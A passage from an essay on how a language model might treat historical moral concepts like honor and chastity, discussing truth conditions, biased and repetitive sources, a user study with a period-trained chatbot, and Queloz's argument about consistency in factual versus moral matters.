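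If the concept was eliminated, the sentence was true, and the model should say so. Harriet had done what it took for a woman to lose her honor. Telling the reader that the neighbor was mistaken would be like correcting a draper for measuring cloth in ells. The model can add that few people in England now judge women this way, and that it isn't doing so itself. It would then acknowledge that the neighbor was right without sharing her point of view, as Moore thinks a historian can.

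If the word has shifted in reference, the model needs to give two answers: the sentence was true in the neighbor's sense, because Harriet had lost her sexual reputation, but it is false in today's sense, because she had not lost her integrity. Otherwise, a reader who knows only the modern sense might conclude that Harriet had cheated someone. If the neighbor's word partially referred to both sexual reputation and integrity, her sentence was neither true nor false.

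If Tocqueville was right that "honor" always meant a person's standing under their group's code, the model could state directly as fact that Harriet lost her honor in 1790, as a historian might state that a certain man was a villein. This would not imply that she deserved to lose it.

Philosophers disagree about which of these accounts is correct, so a model shouldn't answer just "yes" or "no", which would assume one of them without telling the reader. It could report that Harriet had a lover, that her neighbors' code counted this as a loss of honor, and that they stopped treating her with respect. It could add that the truth of the sentence depends on whether the neighbor was also saying that Harriet deserved this treatment. If the reader asks whether she did deserve it, the model can answer that separately.

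### Old moral words as evidence or as error

A general model could also learn something about how to live from texts like the neighbor's letter. Anthropic seems to hope for this, since it writes in the constitution that the human record of culture, history and philosophy is a far better ethical resource than anything it could write. Old concepts sometimes refer to things people still care about but now find hard to name. For example, contempt for a plagiarist is easier to understand in terms of honor than harm. The concept of chastity may also have helped people see that sex can matter in ways that consent alone doesn't capture, as Anscombe thought.

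We could instead treat old moral vocabulary as a record of mistakes. On this view, a model should learn that people once judged women by their chastity, just as it learns that doctors once bled their patients, but it should give those judgments no weight. One reason is that the record is one-sided. Underwood and colleagues point out that published writing disproportionately reflects the experience of elites. The people who wrote about chastity were also mostly men, who bore less of its burden.

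Another reason is that many of the texts repeat one another. Suppose ten writers each considered independently whether chastity deserved special esteem, and each was 60 percent likely to be right. If we start with even odds and all ten say yes, the odds that they are right are (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58 to 1. But if nine copied the first, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, the same as for one writer. A model that learns from all ten texts has no simple way to distinguish these situations. Hume's account of how the condemnation of unchaste women spread suggests there was a lot of copying.

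This is a good reason not to judge a view by how many people held it, but it doesn't show that the first writer was wrong. Some people in the old texts also used the same vocabulary to object, as Seneca the Younger did when he complained about unfaithful husbands. A model that discarded the vocabulary would lose his objection too. Someone who thinks the moral vocabulary of the past was mostly mistaken should be less confident about today's, since people in the past were just as sure of theirs.

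An experiment by Yakura and colleagues shows how easily people infer from different moral verdicts that an earlier period cared less about being good. They assigned 240 people in Britain and the United States to talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral verdicts. Before and after, participants rated how much people a hundred years ago valued being "kind, honest, nice, and good" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked with talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked with GPT-5.5. Yet someone who disapproved of married women working in 1930 may have valued kindness as much as anyone does now, but disagreed about what it required. The researchers caution that talking with such a model doesn't establish what people of the period believed.

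In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025), Queloz explains why a model is more likely to be able to sort truth from error by itself in matters of fact than in matters of value. Truths about the physical world are consistent and support one another, so a model that has read some false statements about phlogiston can discover that they conflict with the rest of what it has learned about chemistry. But Queloz, like Williams, thinks that values can conflict without any of them being mistaken. If refusing a duel was both virtuous and dishonorable, as Tocqueville observed, the conflict doesn't show that either judgment was false. A model that resolved it by dropping honor would have made its moral outlook more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

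Checking claims for consistency can still expose factual errors that supported a moral concept. A model with accurate information about heredity could discount any praise of chastity based on the animal breeders' theory that a female's first mate influences her later offspring by other males, but little praise of chastity relied on that theory. Consistency is less help with the rest, and Queloz concludes that the less a model can depend on truths being consistent with one another, the less people can rely on it to deliberate for them about what to do.
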